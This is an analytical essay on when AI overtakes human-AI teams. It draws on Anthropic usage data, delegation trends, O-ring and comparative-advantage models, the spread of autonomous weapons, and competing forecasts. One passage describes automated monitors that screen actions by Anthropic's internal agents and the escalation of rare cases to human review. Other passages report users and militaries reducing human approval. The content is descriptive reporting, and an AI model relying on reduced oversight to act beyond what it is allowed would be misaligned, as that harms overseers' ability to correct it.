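An agent's failures may also be concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could recognise the tasks at which GPT-5 always succeeded could leave those to the AI, even though its average success rate was poor.

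### When does AI overtake the combination?

Evidence on this is sparse. Nielsen describes HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI test in which doctors tried to improve an AI's answers. They could improve those of an older model, GPT-4o, but not those of GPT-4.1, which came out a few months later. In this test of written answers, doctors may have stopped helping within a single generation of AI.

Data on longer tasks suggest that people still helped in late 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* summarises an analysis of two million uses of Claude. When other software sent Claude a task, Anthropic estimated that Claude succeeded half the time on work that would take a person about 3.5 hours. When someone worked with Claude in a chat, the equivalent task length was about 19 hours. Anthropic attributes the difference to people correcting Claude along the way.

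The comparison isn't a fair test, because the tasks were different and people choose which ones to bring to a chat. Claude also judged its own success. If the gap is real and the 3.5 hours doubled as fast as METR's horizons, AI alone would reach 19 hours in about 10 to 17 months. It still wouldn't be above the automation threshold, because by then people would be working with the better AI too. AI alone overtakes people working with AI only if their combined results improve more slowly, so we can't use METR's trend to predict when that will happen.

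People may also get better at using AI. In its March 2026 Economic Index report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had joined at least six months earlier succeeded about four percentage points more often than newer users, after adjusting for differences such as task, model and country. The more experienced users were less likely to hand over a whole task and more likely to work through it with Claude. However, early adopters may have been more skilled from the start. If practice does help, it raises the automation threshold.

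### How much work do people hand over?

The Economic Index sorts conversations into two groups. In automated ones, Claude does a task with little or no input from the user, and in augmented ones the user works on the task with Claude, learns from it or asks for feedback. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in early 2025 that 43% of use was automated. The January 2026 edition, by Anthropic (2026), gives a comparable series for the Claude.ai website:

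| Date | Automated | Augmented | Whole task handed over with little back-and-forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

The last column is part of the automated share. Chat users were delegating only a little more at the end of 2025 than at the beginning, after a temporary jump in the summer. Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, and the latest edition, from June 2026, gives no new overall percentage.

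These figures probably understate the growth in delegation, because people have moved much of their programming from the website to tools such as Claude Code. If people move the tasks they delegate most to another product, the share on the website can stay flat while total delegation rises. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that producing a blog post took 13 exchanges in the typical chat but a single human instruction in the typical Claude Code session.

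Companies that build Claude into their own software delegate more. A September 2025 report by Anthropic classed 77% of that use as automated. The share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but by then a large part of the data came from Claude Code, which splits programming work into many small requests. The fall may therefore reflect a change in what Anthropic was counting more than a return to human involvement.

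None of these percentages measures whether a person would have improved the result. The "automated" category includes conversations in which a user asks Claude to edit an email and then asks for a more casual version. Someone may check an automated answer carefully after the conversation ends, and Anthropic would have no record of it.

Programmers have handed the most work to agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's interface for developers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic also found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and its 2026 study.

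As people gain experience with Claude Code, they move from approving each action to supervising. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks its models could handle more independence than users give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang".

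People use Claude in many occupations, but only lightly outside programming. By February 2026, people had used it for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations. A task counts if Anthropic has seen anyone use Claude for it, so the figure doesn't measure how many workers do.

Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Automated monitors checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious cases, or about one flagged record in 2,000.

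### How fast are armed forces changing?

Governments have announced large programmes but publish little about how often weapons act without a person. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to develop and supply autonomous systems across the US military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that a four-star officer will lead it, and that the previous new command was Space Command in 2019. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component.

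Planned spending has grown even faster. The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) reports a 2027 request of $54.6 billion for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the previous $226 million. This money has only been requested, and some of it could pay for drones that people still steer.

Drone use is also a poor measure of autonomy. The Straits Times cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, but pilots steer many of those drones by video. *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (Semafor, 2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming cuts off the pilot. Missile defence systems such as Patriot have been able to fire automatically for decades, but the spread of this ability to attack weapons is newer.

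Military policy may follow. Semafor reports that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that people always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were debating similar changes. One British official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Nuclear weapons are an exception so far. Keating says the United States and China agreed in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch them.

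### Why the remaining human work can become more valuable

In some jobs, one badly done task ruins the whole result. The economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring model in 1993, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have applied the idea to AI, and Charles Jones uses the related idea of weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else.

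Suppose a tax return involves four tasks and is worth $1,000 to a client only if all four are right. An accountant who gets each task right 90% of the time produces $656 of value on average. An AI then takes over three of the tasks and gets each right 99% of the time.

| Who does the fourth task | Accuracy on it | Average value of the return |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant, as before | 90% | $873 |
| Accountant, with more time for it | 97% | $941 |
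| AI | 98% | $951 |

Each percentage point of accuracy on the fourth task is worth $7.29 when the accountant does everything and $9.70 once the AI does the other tasks well. The accountant can also put the time saved into the fourth task. Automation therefore makes the accountant's remaining work more valuable, until the AI reaches 98% accuracy on that task. The AI then does better alone, even though its last improvement was small. A worker could see their pay rise for years before this happened and mistake the rise for job security.

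Human attention already limits output at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents worked six hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that those agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Hiring managers put more emphasis on judgement and independence than before, but the junior share of technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%. The people who benefit from the remaining work may therefore not be the ones who lost work.

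Weak links also reduce the benefit to the wider economy. Anthropic first estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. The estimate fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for Claude's failures, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 after allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up. It assumes what models could do in late 2025, so better models would raise it.

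A paper by Korinek, Jones and others explores what could happen to wages by 2030. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) summarises its three scenarios, which the economists stress are not forecasts:

| By 2030, compared with no further AI effect | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in office and professional work | Not reported | −0.3% | −11.5% |
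| Wages in other work | Not reported | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Overall unemployment | 3.9% | Not reported | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI automates about half of office and professional work. Wages rise in manual and interpersonal jobs because that work becomes scarce compared with what AI produces. The average person doesn't necessarily benefit, since workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45.2%.

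### Does comparative advantage guarantee useful work?

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can gain by dividing work even if one of them is better at everything. It works because the better party's time is limited.

Suppose an AI can write ten reports or check 100 invoices in an hour, while a person can write one report or check 50 invoices. A company has an hour of the AI's time and an hour of the person's, and needs 50 invoices checked. If the AI works alone, it spends half an hour on the invoices and writes five reports in the rest. If the person checks the invoices, the AI can write ten reports. The person's help therefore allows five more reports, even though the person is slower at both tasks.

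This doesn't guarantee good pay. Checking 50 invoices takes the AI half an hour, so if an hour of AI time costs $2, the company has no reason to pay a person more than $1 an hour. As AI becomes cheaper and more plentiful, the person may still be useful but unable to live on the wage.

The principle also doesn't apply when the person and the AI work on the same case and the person makes the result worse. Suppose an office has 1,100 insurance claims and its AI can process only 1,000. Working alone, the AI is 95% accurate and the person is 85% accurate, but accuracy falls to 93% when the person reviews the AI's decisions.

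| Person's job | Right from the AI's 1,000 | Right from the other 100 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Review the AI's claims | 930 | 0 | 930 |
| Decide the other claims | 950 | 85 | 1,035 |

The same person lowers the total by 20 as a reviewer and raises it by 85 when working separately. Comparative advantage applies only when each party's output adds to the other's, which is true of separate claims but not of a shared decision. It therefore supports giving people their own work, but not putting a person in every AI system's loop. Once the AI has time for all 1,100 claims, comparative advantage leaves no separate work for the person.

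### Fast and slow forecasts

Nielsen argues that the human-in-the-loop approach "must die or be drastically reduced". He distinguishes agency (deciding what to do) from judgement (choosing methods and assessing quality along the way). He thinks AI is quickly reducing the value of human judgement, while agency remains essential. He expects a period in which most competent professionals make an AI's work worse but the very best still improve it.

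| Who | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen, 2025 | By 2030, AI surpasses people in areas such as legal document review, routine surgery and translation | Each new model leaves people less to improve |
| Claude users, 2026 | More than one in three think AI could handle most of their work within a year | Not asked |
| Peter McCrory, Anthropic economist, 2026 | AI does not noticeably raise unemployment within a year | AI's abilities are uneven, and complex work still needs people |

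The survey covered about 9,700 regular Claude users, about 30% of whom worked in computing and mathematical jobs, so it is weak evidence about workers in general. Respondents also described what AI would be able to do, not what their employers would let it do.

Fortune (2026) reports McCrory's forecast and his finding that there is no occupation on the US government's list in which Claude handles every task. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), he argues that human oversight is most valuable on the most complex tasks, because Claude struggles most with them. Axios notes that Anthropic has an interest in making its technology seem revolutionary, though that would give its economist little reason to play down the effect on jobs.

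The fast and slow forecasts can both be right because they describe different things. AI could overtake people at dozens of tasks without raising unemployment much, if each job still included tasks where it hadn't. Legal requirements for human oversight could also keep people involved after they stopped improving results.

Nielsen's argument is strongest for single decisions with a right answer. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person. But a person can still improve a better AI's results on selected cases, as happened with Google DeepMind's fact-checker. Nielsen accepts this and recommends sending analysts only the forecasts that the AI is unsure about.

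Nielsen's claim about judgement is weaker for long projects. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research, and the agents failed at the kind of judgement that Nielsen expects people to give up first. His prediction could still prove right for later models, and repeating the experiment every year would be a good test.

### Will other fields repeat the history of chess?

Nielsen expects the balance to shift field by field, so each field would have its own period in which people and AI do best together. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) fits this uneven timing. It tested whether the software trend held in fields such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

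A field where AI's horizon is 100 times shorter than in software would be between six and seven doublings behind, or about two to four years at four to seven months per doubling. The delay could be much longer if the field lacks data or if mistakes take years to appear.

After chess engines clearly overtook the best human players, teams of humans and engines stayed useful for roughly 3 to 9 years in faster games and 13 to 20 years in correspondence games. The importance of time is the part of this record most likely to apply in other fields. People stopped being useful first where they had only seconds to think, as they do when intercepting a missile or blocking a fraudulent payment.

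The number of years is much less likely to carry over, because it depends partly on how much the person and the AI know in common. If the model by Amin and colleagues is right, in a field where their knowledge overlaps very heavily, AI would go straight from being worse than the person to being better alone, with no period of successful mixed teams. A field with very little overlap could keep its mixed teams far longer than chess did.

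Chess players and engines have the same information about the board, but a nurse may know that a patient has stopped eating when the hospital's system has no record of it. Her advantage could last through many generations of better AI and then disappear once the hospital starts recording meals.
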